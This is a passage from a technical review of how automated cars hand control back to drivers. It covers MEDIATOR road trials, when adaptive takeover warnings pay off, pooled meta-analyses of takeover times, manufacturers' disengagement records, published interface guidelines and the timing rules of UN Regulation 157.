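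MEDIATOR's Swedish road test was the most realistic of these trials, and it had the weakest default interface. Fifty people each took two drives of about an hour, one with the full interface and one with the simpler default. A professional driver controlled the car from the right-hand seat, and the participants, who knew this, acted as if the car were automated. The default used icons and plain sounds, with no distraction warnings and no countdown to the next handover. Some participants couldn't tell whether its crossed-out steering wheel meant that the automation was already off.

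During the first seven minutes, when drivers were supposed to supervise the car as at Level 2, the full interface shortened their longest distraction from a median of 1.8 seconds to 1.0 (27 drivers). The distraction warnings then switched off at Level 3, because drivers were allowed to look away. At a planned handover from Level 3 to Level 2, the experimenter had to prompt 8 drivers with the full interface and 21 with the simple one. The countdown and the stated reason for the handover probably account for much of this difference, and a fixed interface could include both.

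Fatigue developed similarly with both versions. Most participants preferred the full interface, but with age this preference weakened and the full interface's workload rose relative to the simple one's. In a later test on Swedish roads, seven professional drivers each drove a one-hour route ten times, and the distraction warning was too sensitive.

Recent work has focused more on deriving adaptive rules than on trying them out. Neither Gomaa and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues had drivers try an adaptive interface, and Wan and colleagues did not use their 2026 prediction model to control a warning.

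### When a switch pays

Suppose the car switches to a special request whenever it detects a certain state, such as a phone in the driver's hand. A correct switch gains *g* compared with the fixed default, and a wrong switch loses *l*. If the detected state is real with probability *p*, the average result of switching is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive only if

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

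If a wrong switch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the car must be right more than half the time for switching to help on average. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold rises to about 67 percent, and if it is three times the benefit, to 75 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 drivers are holding a phone when the request comes. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity catches 90 percent of them, or 18. If it also has 90 percent specificity, it correctly clears 90 percent of the other 80 drivers and wrongly flags 8. The interface then switches for 26 drivers, and 18 of those switches, or 69 percent, are correct. Switching is beneficial overall if a wrong switch does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, but not if it does three times as much.

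Even in the favourable case, the benefit is tiny. For every 100 takeovers, the 18 correct switches gain 18*g* and the 8 wrong ones lose 16*g*, a net gain of 2*g*. If unfamiliar requests slowed drivers down even slightly, that gain would disappear.

How common the state is matters as much as the quality of the detector.

| Drivers in the state | Detections that are correct | Largest loss at which switching still pays |
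|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.47 × *g* |
| 20% | 69% | 2.25 × *g* |
| 50% | 90% | 9 × *g* |

Real detectors may come close to these figures in the laboratory. MEDIATOR's *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance* gives an accuracy of about 90 percent for an early fatigue detector and an F-score of 92.75 percent for detecting eyes off the road. The F-score combines the share of real cases caught with the share of detections that are correct. Accuracy alone is not enough for this calculation. If one driver in ten is tired, software that always reports an alert driver is 90 percent accurate but detects no tired drivers.

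Switching also has to do better than giving the special request to everyone. In the illustrative example, giving it to everyone would gain 20*g* and lose 80*l* per 100 takeovers, while switching would gain 18*g* and lose 8*l*. Switching is the best choice only when *l*, the loss from a wrong switch, is between *g*/36 (about 3 percent of *g*) and 2.25*g*. Below that range, giving the request to everyone is better.

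The interface should not drop the sound for a driver who seems to be watching the road, because a mistake would do far more harm than a correct switch would do good. An early reminder is a better candidate for switching. It helps a driver absorbed in a game and only mildly annoys one who is already watching, and a mistake is unlikely to cause a crash.

### A signal drivers can learn

The calculation treats each takeover separately, but drivers also learn from one takeover to the next. A driver who gets a request once a month has few chances to learn to recognize it. If the request was first a vibrating seat, then a voice, and now a text message, the driver may have to work out what it means before responding.

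*Guidelines safe HMI design* (Van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2023) describes MEDIATOR's compromise, in which every interaction follows the same sequence of three signals separated by two intervals, and only the timing, intensity and modality can vary. If the driver seems unfit to take over, the next signal comes sooner and may be stronger. The team argues that tailoring the sequence to every situation would make it hard to learn. They also want the sequence and its colour meanings to be similar across all makes of car, even though manufacturers would like their own designs.

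Drivers generally understood this fixed sequence, but MEDIATOR didn't compare it with a varying one, so the road tests can't show how much keeping it fixed helped. Some participants found the sequence too slow and wanted to adjust it. In Sweden, the full interface, with its coloured lights and several screens, was no better than the simple one at helping people understand what they had to do or were allowed to do in each mode.

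The case for adapting is strongest when no single takeover request suits every driver. A warning strong enough to rouse a dozing driver will startle one who is watching the road, and people who find a system annoying may stop using it. Changing the warning's timing or strength deals with much of this, and drivers have nothing new to learn because they already know the signal. Changing a signal's location or meaning is riskier, and experiments have so far found gains too small to justify it.

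An experiment with three groups could settle whether it helps to adapt the request to the driver's distraction. All three would get the same good fixed request with sound, vibration and a message. The first group would get only that, the second would also get an early notice every time, and the third would get the early notice only when the car detects distraction. The experiment would need to run for weeks, with a few takeovers per driver, and include some wrong detections. The most informative takeover would be the first in which the signal differs from what the driver has come to expect.

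## What pooled studies and road tests confirm

Most of the rules examined so far come from one or two simulator experiments, each with a few dozen drivers. Researchers can check these results by pooling many experiments or by studying takeovers in real cars. Pooling has confirmed several effects on takeover time but very few on takeover quality. Road evidence is scarce, and the most quoted numbers come from trained test drivers who were watching the traffic.

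### 520 average takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

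The 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, so many drivers need longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* wrongly describes it as the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as holding a tablet and not holding one, where little else differs. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses more data but mixes real effects with differences in how laboratories run their experiments. Finally, they fitted a model that estimates the effect of each factor while accounting for takeovers being generally faster in some studies than in others.

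The table gives the results of the paired comparisons and the model. The model's baseline is a typical experiment in which the driver has a visual task but nothing in their hands, the request includes a sound, the situation is urgent and no other vehicles affect the manoeuvre. The predicted takeover time for this baseline is 2.15 seconds.

| Change | Average difference within experiments (s) | Model's takeover time after the change (s) |
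|---|---|---|
| More time, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 | 3.43 |
| Device in the driver's hands | +1.33 | 2.71 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | not in the model |
| Visual request without sound or vibration | +1.41 | 2.66 |
| Other vehicles to take into account | +0.49 | 2.58 |
| No visual task | −0.29 | 1.95 |

The paired comparisons for sound and for traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Every effect has the same direction in both columns, which is good evidence that it is real, but the sizes differ. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to takeover time by one method and 0.56 by the other. Age had no consistent effect, even though six studies compared age groups, in most cases with average ages decades apart. Requests that pointed to the hazard's location had almost no effect on takeover time.

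Takeover times also depend heavily on the laboratory. After the model accounts for all these factors, about 78 percent of the remaining variance lies between studies and 22 percent between conditions in the same study. In the typical experiment, a study one standard deviation above the average would report about 3.1 seconds, and one as far below it would report 1.5. That gap is wider than the effect of any factor in the table. If a designer compares a takeover time for one display from Munich with a time for another display from Michigan, the difference therefore mostly reflects the laboratories.

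Zhang and colleagues gave every average the same weight to prevent a few large studies from dominating, so an experiment with 20 people counted as much as one with more than 100. Most of the experiments also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages look better than they should.

One detail of the method suggests that slow drivers are slower than the earlier estimates in this report allowed. Where a study gave only a median, Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by 1.123, the usual ratio of mean to median in 14 studies that reported both. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution, that ratio equals e^(σ²/2), so

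σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

compared with 0.32 for Körber and colleagues' younger drivers in dense traffic. With the same mean of 3.52 seconds but the wider spread, 95 percent of drivers would respond within 6.9 seconds instead of 5.7, and 99 percent within 9.6 instead of 7.1. This is a rough calculation, since a few extreme values can raise the ratio. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

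They also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so a condition that slows the average driver by half a second will usually slow the slowest drivers by more.

### Tasks, information and experimental conditions

Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 automation, covering takeover quality as well as time. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that used the same abilities as driving, such as visual tasks. The evidence that short time budgets made takeovers worse was weak. Giving drivers supporting information during the takeover had no effect overall.

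The weak result on time budgets is surprising, because drivers in many experiments braked and swerved harder when they had less time. Part of the reason may be that drivers with a longer budget start later, which counts as worse timing, but then drive more smoothly, which counts as better quality. The review by Liang and colleagues cites Weaver and DeLucia and a 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues as finding that the budget has a significant influence. "Weak evidence" is the more cautious description, and a designer who reads only the review by Liang and colleagues could miss it.

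The null result on information support is a reason for caution about giving drivers reasons, lane recommendations or augmented reality, but it doesn't show that every such design is ineffective. Some designs in the earlier experiments helped and others hurt, so their average effect could be zero.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) examined whether different types of experiment produce different results. It collected 150 average takeover times from 36 simulator papers and grouped the experiments by similar conditions. Three quarters of the times were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no non-driving task, had shorter takeover times and fewer crashes.

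Those experiments also lacked a task, so this doesn't show that a basic simulator makes people faster. In Zhang and colleagues' larger collection, the averages were 2.67 seconds for basic simulators, 2.84 for mid-range ones, and 2.57 for moving simulators and real cars combined. Simulator quality was not a useful predictor in their model.

Soares and colleagues also point out conflicting results on weather. One experiment found that fog made takeovers worse, and another found that drivers responded faster in rain. Both may be true, because a driver can respond quickly in bad weather and still handle the car badly.

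### Opposite results on traffic and urgency

In a more recent meta-analysis, summarised by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation. They estimated the percentage by which each factor lengthens or shortens takeover time. Some of their results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Factor | Sekadakis and Yannis | Zhang and colleagues |
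|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10.8% shorter for each step up in volume | 20% longer if the driver has to consider other vehicles |
| Urgency | 36.7% longer for urgent requests | 37% shorter for urgent situations |
| Time budget | 1.8% longer for each extra second | 1.35 s longer with the larger of two budgets |
| Takeover request | 64.7% shorter than with no request | 0.58 s shorter than with no request |

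Pooling studies can reverse the direction of an effect, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' data. Within single experiments, drivers took over faster when the request had a sound than when it was only visual. Across all the studies, however, takeovers averaged 2.80 seconds with a sound and 2.33 seconds without one. This happened because many of the conditions without a sound had no request at all, and these were mostly Level 2 experiments in which drivers were supposed to be watching the road already.

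Something similar could explain the traffic result. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that heavy traffic makes drivers more attentive. This is plausible for Level 2 drivers, and Du, Kim and colleagues saw a hint of it in some of their students. But an attentive driver still has to find a gap, and in the Munich experiment drivers started their manoeuvre almost a second later when there was traffic.

The end point of the measurement may matter more than the level of automation. The Munich delay came only after drivers had their hands on the wheel, so an experiment that stops timing at a button press would record any gain from attentiveness but miss most of the time spent deciding. If the studies with heavy traffic more often timed button presses, pooling would understate the delay caused by traffic, or even make traffic appear to shorten takeovers.

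Scenarios could also be responsible. Heavy traffic often means slow traffic, and a takeover in a jam may require only gentle braking. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, noted that earlier results on the effect of the scenario were mixed. They divided eight scenarios into lane-keeping and lane-changing ones and tested them on highways and in cities. A meta-analysis could use the same division, since traffic should delay lane changes more than lane keeping.

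*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026) describes a simulator study with 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers at 10 and 30 vehicles per kilometre, with no empty-road condition. In Munich, nearly all of the delay appeared between an empty road and 10 vehicles per kilometre, so more experiments that compare two busy roads won't settle how traffic density affects takeover.

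The two urgency results are nearly opposite, and the word "urgent" probably means different things in them. Zhang and colleagues classed a situation as highly urgent if a collision was at most 8 seconds away or if drivers were told to react as fast as possible. "Urgent" can also describe a request that sounds insistent. Drivers respond quickly when they have little time, but a harsh alarm with plenty of time left may not have that effect, and Borojeni and colleagues found that it slowed people down on bends.

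Estimates of how much the time budget affects takeover time also differ in size. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues quote its average takeover times for the most common budgets: 1.14 seconds for a 3-second budget, 2.05 for 4 seconds, 2.69 for 6 and 3.04 for 7. Takeover time therefore rises by nearly half a second for each extra second of budget, close to the 0.4 seconds in Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment. An increase of 1.8 percent per second would add only about 0.05 seconds for a driver who takes 2.72 seconds.

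Both slopes could be right for different ranges of time budget. Drivers use much of the extra time when the budget grows from 3 to 7 seconds but hardly any when it grows from 30 to 60, so a single slope across the whole range comes out small. If the Athens model also includes urgency, that variable would account for part of the budget's effect. Neither slope is a safe guide for an adaptive interface, which would mostly choose between about 6 and 12 seconds.

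Sekadakis and Yannis also associate head-up displays with takeover times that are 14.8 percent shorter, a gain of 0.4 seconds on a takeover of 2.72 seconds. Shi, Chai and colleagues found a gain of only 0.02 seconds in an experiment where every request included beeps. Gomaa and colleagues, who mention no sound, found gains of between 0.19 and 0.62 seconds in their display experiment. The pooled gain falls within that range, and silent requests in some of the pooled studies might account for much of it. The experiments with head-up displays may also have had better sounds or easier tasks, which a comparison between studies can't rule out.

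### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Most meta-analyses use takeover time because nearly every experiment reports it. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more variation in lane position and somewhat more crashes. Short warnings could explain both the faster responses and the worse outcomes, because they force drivers to act quickly and leave them little room. A faster response therefore doesn't by itself show that a display is safer.

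Zhang and colleagues also concluded that a low average takeover time need not be a design goal. They would rather engineers give drivers enough time by extending the range of sensors or using signals from other cars.

Pooling data on takeover quality is much harder because experimenters measure it in so many ways. Cao and colleagues counted the quality measures in 71 papers, each of which reported at least one. The most common was the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which appeared in 19 papers. Minimum time to collision appeared in 17 and the number of collisions in 7.

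Even papers with the same measure may not be comparable. Some researchers record the lowest time to collision during the whole manoeuvre, while others record the time to collision at the driver's first action, before the dangerous part. Lane deviation is also hard to compare across scenarios, because a large deviation would show poor control on an empty straight road but can be part of a good manoeuvre when the driver has to steer around a wreck.

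Crashes are the most important outcome, but they are rare in experiments. Only 8 of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported crash figures. Four of those had no crashes, and in the other four the rates went as high as 60 percent, depending on the time budget, the driver's task and where the driver was looking. An average of these rates would depend on which experiments were included, so it would not estimate the crash rate on real roads.

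Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the takeover time for every event, along with the minimum time to collision and the peak accelerations. Anyone could then apply one definition to all the data, instead of trying to reconcile averages that teams calculated differently.

### Takeovers recorded by car manufacturers

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report when the automation disengages. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the records from 2014 to 2017, and Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from that analysis. The four manufacturers' average takeover times were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

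That overall figure must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because a plain average of four values that include both ends of that range would be at least 1.40. Most of the recorded takeovers therefore came from the companies with the fastest drivers.

Liang and colleagues compare the 1.14 seconds with Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 and conclude that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The times do differ, but the drivers were doing a different task, so we can learn little about simulators from the comparison.

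Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the drivers in the first batch of records, from September 2014 to November 2015. Google reported that its test drivers had rigorous training in which they proved their skills in challenging conditions such as a rain simulator. The drivers stayed constantly alert and had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. They were supervising the car, as a Level 2 driver does, without a distracting task such as Tetris.

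| Company | Takeovers after a system failure | Average time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Of these 652 takeovers, 639 happened on streets and 13 on highways, where drivers took 1.00 second on average, though most Level 3 research concerns motorways. Several other companies reported only that their drivers took less than a second, which was too vague to analyse. The times run from the car's alert to the driver taking control, and Dixit and colleagues note that they leave out the time needed to perceive the problem.

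Zhang and colleagues' model allows a fairer comparison. For a Level 2 car, a driver with no visual task, a request with a sound and an urgent situation, it predicts a takeover time of 1.47 seconds, which is much closer to 1.14 than to 2.72. Most of the apparent difference between road and simulator therefore comes from whether the driver was supervising the car or doing something else.

The two companies' records also suggest that constant practice wasn't the main reason for the quick responses. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Google about 1.1, yet their average response times were practically identical. Watching the road seems a better explanation, and an owner who has stopped watching is unlikely to respond as quickly as either group. Dixit and colleagues also cite research in which drivers braked about 0.27 seconds later in their own cars than in test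 vehicles.

### Takeovers on tracks and public roads

A direct comparison needs similar drivers doing the same thing in a simulator and in a car. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) attempted this in *Transition to Manual*. A literature table in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists their average takeover times as 3.08 seconds on the road in a Tesla Model S and 4.56 seconds in the simulator. In both settings drivers had no other task, and the time was measured to the end of the takeover, not to their first input.

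Drivers in the simulator were therefore almost 1.5 seconds slower, possibly in part because they were in no physical danger. If so, a time budget based on simulator results could be slightly longer than an attentive driver needs on a real road. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for drivers who are reading or asleep, because it didn't test any.

Zhang and colleagues note that a simulator may give the wrong number of seconds but still show correctly which of two conditions makes drivers take over faster. Designers should therefore have more confidence in a simulator's finding that a hand-held phone delays takeovers than in its estimate of the length of the delay. An interface that calculates a time budget in seconds, such as the one Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose, needs the estimate to be right too.

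There is some road evidence for the effect of tasks. The delays Marberger measured on a real road after awkward tasks agree in direction, and roughly in size, with the pooled simulator results on hand-held objects.

Blanco and colleagues tested drivers on a closed track in 2015. According to Favaro and colleagues' table, the drivers wrote emails, set up a navigation system or searched the internet, and received a warning 30 seconds before the automation switched off. Their average time to first input ranged from 0.7 to 3.6 seconds, whereas drivers in a simulator took almost 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown. This difference is large enough to make any rule about very long time budgets doubtful until someone compares the two warning times in the same setting.

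On public roads, researchers can safely test only takeovers without a hazard. For *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), twenty people drove a set route through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area while a hidden operator acted as the automation, a method called Wizard of Oz. Liang and colleagues' review, which cites this study under Rydström's name, lists it among those that found right-skewed takeover times. The long tail of slow drivers is therefore not caused by the simulator.

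Tests of real cars can also show how much warning the automation gives, which a simulator can only assume. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two vehicles reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave the lane. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest of the 520 group averages in Zhang and colleagues' collection, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow. Designers can't choose between 8 and 12 seconds of warning for such failures, and the only remedies are better detection or a car that can hold its lane without the driver.

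### What a simulator session leaves out

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' paired comparisons, drivers who could anticipate the request took over about half a second sooner, and drivers who had already done one takeover were a second faster the next time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the overall average probably understates how long a first takeover takes.

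Owners get far less practice than participants in experiments, since weeks or months can pass between takeover requests. An experiment could imitate this by inviting people back after a month or two and recording only their response to the first request. Repeating requests within an hour can't show how quickly the effect of practice wears off.

Sessions are also short, and drivers take time to get bored. In a simulator experiment by Bourrelly and colleagues, which Soares and colleagues review, longer periods of automated driving led to later responses and sharper manoeuvres. Other results are less clear. Feldhütter and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions meant to cause more and less fatigue, and suggested that short rests or naps had revived some drivers. Favaro and colleagues found no steady decline with time in automation among their 40 drivers. Zhang and colleagues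 had to leave the duration of automated driving out of their analysis because so many papers didn't report it.

Danger is hard to simulate. People who are afraid of crashing may respond sooner, as drivers did in Eriksson and colleagues' road test, or they may freeze or brake too hard. Researchers cannot ethically put a sleepy volunteer in front of a real wreck at 120 km/h, so they will have to learn how danger changes behaviour from incidents on the road.

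Older drivers are another gap in the evidence. In the six studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, the older groups' average ages ranged from 37 to 71, and Zhang's team recommends testing people over 80. In Favaro and colleagues' simulator, drivers over 55 stayed closer to their line after taking over than both younger groups did. But Soares and colleagues review an experiment in which Wu and colleagues found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse for older drivers and not for younger ones. Older people who volunteer for a simulator study may also be fitter and more confident than others of their age.

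Favaro and colleagues' experiment also shows why drivers' opinions are a weak substitute for road evidence. Their car handed over control on an S-shaped bend with a sound and an icon on the centre screen, and drivers had to stay in their lane. They left it in 69 percent of cases, and the average maximum drift rose from 3 feet (0.9 metres) at 55 mph to 6.5 feet (2 metres) at 65 mph. Yet all but one of the 40 drivers described their takeover as successful. Half said they hadn't seen the icon, and about a third of the drivers who first accelerated and steered remembered braking instead. Liang and colleagues based their rule on satisfaction ratings and preferred time budgets, which are also drivers' opinions and may be unreliable in the same way.

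### The steps from an experiment to a rule

An effect found in one experiment should be repeated in another laboratory, ideally with different drivers and a different road, before it is built into a car. Pooling the results shows whether the effect holds across laboratories and how large it usually is. The adaptive rule then has to be tested against the best fixed default, because an effect can be real and still too small to justify changing the interface from one takeover to the next. Finally, the rule has to work on the road with people who own the car.

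The three findings that adaptive interfaces most often rely on have stopped at different points.

| Step | Time: a longer budget gives smoother takeovers | Display: a head-up message works better | Complexity: busy surroundings need more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | Yes | Yes, with requests that had no reported sound | Yes, with vehicles in the neighbouring lanes |
| Replication | Yes, though the size of the gain varies | No gain when the request also beeped | No delay when all the traffic was oncoming |
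| Pooling | Clear for takeover time, weak for quality | 14.8% faster, but not from paired comparisons alone | Contradictory |
| Adaptive rule against the best fixed default | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Road | Single budgets, no comparison | Whole interfaces, not display positions | Rush-hour takeovers without a hazard |

Research on time budgets is furthest along. The evidence consistently shows that very short budgets are bad, but it is still unclear whether a budget calculated for each driver improves on a fixed one of, say, 10 seconds. The display finding weakened when it was replicated, and the rule to switch between displays failed even in the experiment it came from. The strongest single experiment is on complexity, but the pooled evidence on complexity is the least clear, so researchers need to agree on a definition before more pooling will help.

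None of the three includes a comparison with a good fixed default, which could be made without a road test. Trials of interfaces that adapt to the driver have come closer to making this comparison, but they used small groups or weak defaults.

Road tests are needed mainly to detect rare failures. If drivers complete *n* independent takeovers under a design rule without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). The Delft experiment by Liang and colleagues had 513 takeovers and no crashes. If those takeovers were independent, this would rule out only crash rates above roughly 0.6 percent, or one takeover in 170. The actual upper limit is higher because the same 57 drivers took over nine times each. To show that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 ends in a crash, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 takeovers without one, which only a fleet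 of cars in daily use can supply.

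## What published guidelines and regulations require

Manufacturers have to choose an interface long before a fleet has produced 30,000 takeovers. They can consult published guidelines, which are voluntary and contain almost no numbers, but they must meet the regulations wherever they sell the car. The regulations contain a few exact numbers, which rule out several of the adaptive designs that researchers have proposed.

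### Four sets of guidelines

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring clubs, published ten recommendations for interfaces in automated cars. Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, derived them from earlier guidelines and 96 studies.

*Human Factors Guidelines report 4* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021) contains 60 guidelines written for the Dutch road authority and gives the source of most of them. Two of these sources are NHTSA's 2018 human factors guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 automation and a 2020 checklist by Schömig and colleagues that experts use to evaluate the interfaces of automated cars. The NHTSA and checklist rows in the table cover the rules that the report adopted from each.

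| Guidelines | Timing | Modality | Escalation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA Foundation | Enough time to regain control safely | Several senses, with sound or vibration to recover attention | In stages, stronger as time runs short | Standard symbols, status always visible |
| NHTSA | Timely notice of the need to take over | No rule adopted | Make the urgency clear | Help drivers form an accurate picture of the system |
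| Expert checklist | Timely notice of any change of state | Several senses for urgent messages | Wording that matches the urgency | At most five colours, with their usual meanings |
| TNO | Neither too early nor too late | Sound for anything urgent, vibration through the control to use | Mild warning first, urgent one later | In-car signs that match road signs |

None of these rules gives a number of seconds, and "sufficient time" doesn't help a designer choose between 8 and 12 seconds of warning. Only four of the 60 Dutch guidelines concern cars that drive themselves without supervision, and two of those come from NHTSA. One of the other two is that the car should check that the driver is ready before a planned handover.

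The Dutch team is more specific about what the message should contain. When time is short, it should give only the action the driver has to take. When there is time, the car should give the reason first. After an emergency, the car can explain what happened. This later explanation is a useful idea that has received little attention in takeover experiments. It takes none of the driver's time during the manoeuvre and could still help them understand the next request.

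Another Dutch guideline, written for devices such as navigation systems, is to hold back less urgent messages until the driver's workload falls. Applied to a takeover request, it would delay the warning in heavy traffic, when drivers probably need more time.

### Where the advice comes from

The AAA and Dutch guidelines agree on most points, partly because they draw on the same group of experts. For the AAA guidelines, Mehrotra and colleagues began with 17 guidelines from three earlier sources, including a set by Naujoks and colleagues. Naujoks also co-wrote the checklist that the Dutch team used. Both documents contain nearly the same sentence about showing important information close to the driver's "expected line of sight".

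None of the eight entries in the Dutch reference list is a takeover experiment, and one is a 1996 NASA memorandum on aviation automation. The advice to escalate in stages comes from NHTSA's 2016 general guidance on driver–vehicle interfaces. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that many established warning guidelines predate automated cars. Designers of collision warnings can assume that the driver is already holding the wheel, but a takeover request must also work for a driver who is reading a book.

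Mehrotra and colleagues did use takeover experiments. They searched 13,899 articles and kept 96 studies, 59 percent of them on Level 3 and most of them in simulators or laboratories. From these they drew five further guidelines, and a suggestion needed support from only one study to enter the first list. They then counted how many of the 96 interfaces followed each guideline and likened the count to strength of evidence. But the count measures how often researchers chose to build interfaces that way, regardless of whether the interfaces worked.

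One of the five was to tailor alerts to the driver's state, as detected by a monitoring system. Four of the 96 interfaces did this, and the idea does not appear in the final ten recommendations. The final ten do include two other adaptive ideas, making the alert stronger as time runs out (13 interfaces) and adding stages if the driver doesn't respond (10). These depend on the time left or on whether the driver has responded, which a car can measure far more reliably than distraction.

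### The AAA Foundation's follow-up experiment

In a simulator study of 54 people, the same group then compared two interfaces based on the recommendations (Wang, Parker and colleagues, 2023). The participants' average age was about 20, and 42 were men. The report has the same main title as the earlier one, *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*.

Half of the drivers got a staged request, in which the words "Takeover control" appeared on the instrument panel and a plain beep followed up to 5 seconds later. The other half got text, a pictogram and a spoken instruction at once. Everyone drove at Levels 0 to 3 on a straight road with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit. At Level 3, they watched a video on a tablet until the car met a traffic jam and a swerving vehicle.

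| Measure at Level 3 | Staged | All at once | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (s) | 5.89 | 4.90 | 0.36 |
| Hardest braking after the takeover (m/s²) | 4.48 | 3.51 | 0.31 |
| Glances away from the road | 9.0 | 7.3 | below 0.001 |
| Glances at the instrument panel | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

(Takeover time here runs from the moment the automation switched off, about 2 seconds before the first warning, until the driver touched the wheel or a pedal.)

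Drivers who got everything at once looked away from the road less often, perhaps because they had already heard the information shown on the panel. Of 21 tests of the interface at Level 3, only the two on glance counts showed reliable differences. At Level 1, where drivers were still steering, those with the staged request braked harder after the takeover. The report's summary mentions an effect of the interface on speed, but the tests show no effect on average speed at any level (p between 0.39 and 0.83).

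The team also removed takeover times above 8 seconds before running statistical tests, to make the data fit a bell curve, which excluded the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. The published averages seem to include those drivers, since the staged group at Level 1 averaged 7.00 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.55, which is impossible if nobody took longer than 8 seconds.

The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the recommendations, because both interfaces followed some of them and neither was compared with one that ignored them. The two interfaces also differed in timing, sound and content at once, so even if one had clearly performed better, the experiment would not have shown which recommendation was responsible. If anything, the results count slightly against the AAA Foundation's own example of a staged alert, "first visual, then auditory". A person watching a video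 can easily miss a silent first stage. The staged warnings that worked well in other experiments, such as Zhang and colleagues' spoken "attention please", began with sound.

### Request, escalation and stop under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between directions. A UN treaty record lists 57 parties. According to legislation on EUR-Lex, the EU intends to make the regulation compulsory for approving automated cars. The United States has no federal equivalent. The times below come from the UN text in force since January 2023.

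| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal plus sound, vibration or both, and stop any films or games on its own displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the request stronger and add a haptic warning, such as vibration, until the request ends |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, begin the minimum risk manoeuvre with hazard lights on |
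| At standstill | Switch the automation off, and keep it off until the engine is next started |

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It can stop in its lane or, if it can change lanes by itself, move to a safer place such as the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes the 10 seconds as the time a car must give its driver. This is correct for the wait before the stop, but the 10 seconds is not a time budget, because an obstacle can be much closer than 10 seconds away. While the request is active, the automation must keep driving and deal with any such obstacle, and it must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

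If a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a wreck 200 metres ahead, it can ask its driver to take over and brake at 1.9 m/s² in the meantime. It would then stop just before the wreck after about 14 seconds. After 10 seconds, the driver has had time to look around and the car is still travelling at about 31 km/h.

Most of the takeover experiments would look very different under Regulation 157. A car whose automation switches off as the takeover request sounds, as it did in Munich, could not get approval. In an approved car, the main danger may be that the driver grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane while the car is already braking safely. If so, the quality of the takeover matters more than its speed, and guidelines that reward fast reactions could increase the danger.

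For planned events, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. If the car keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the shortest time budget is

10 + speed / (2 × 4) seconds

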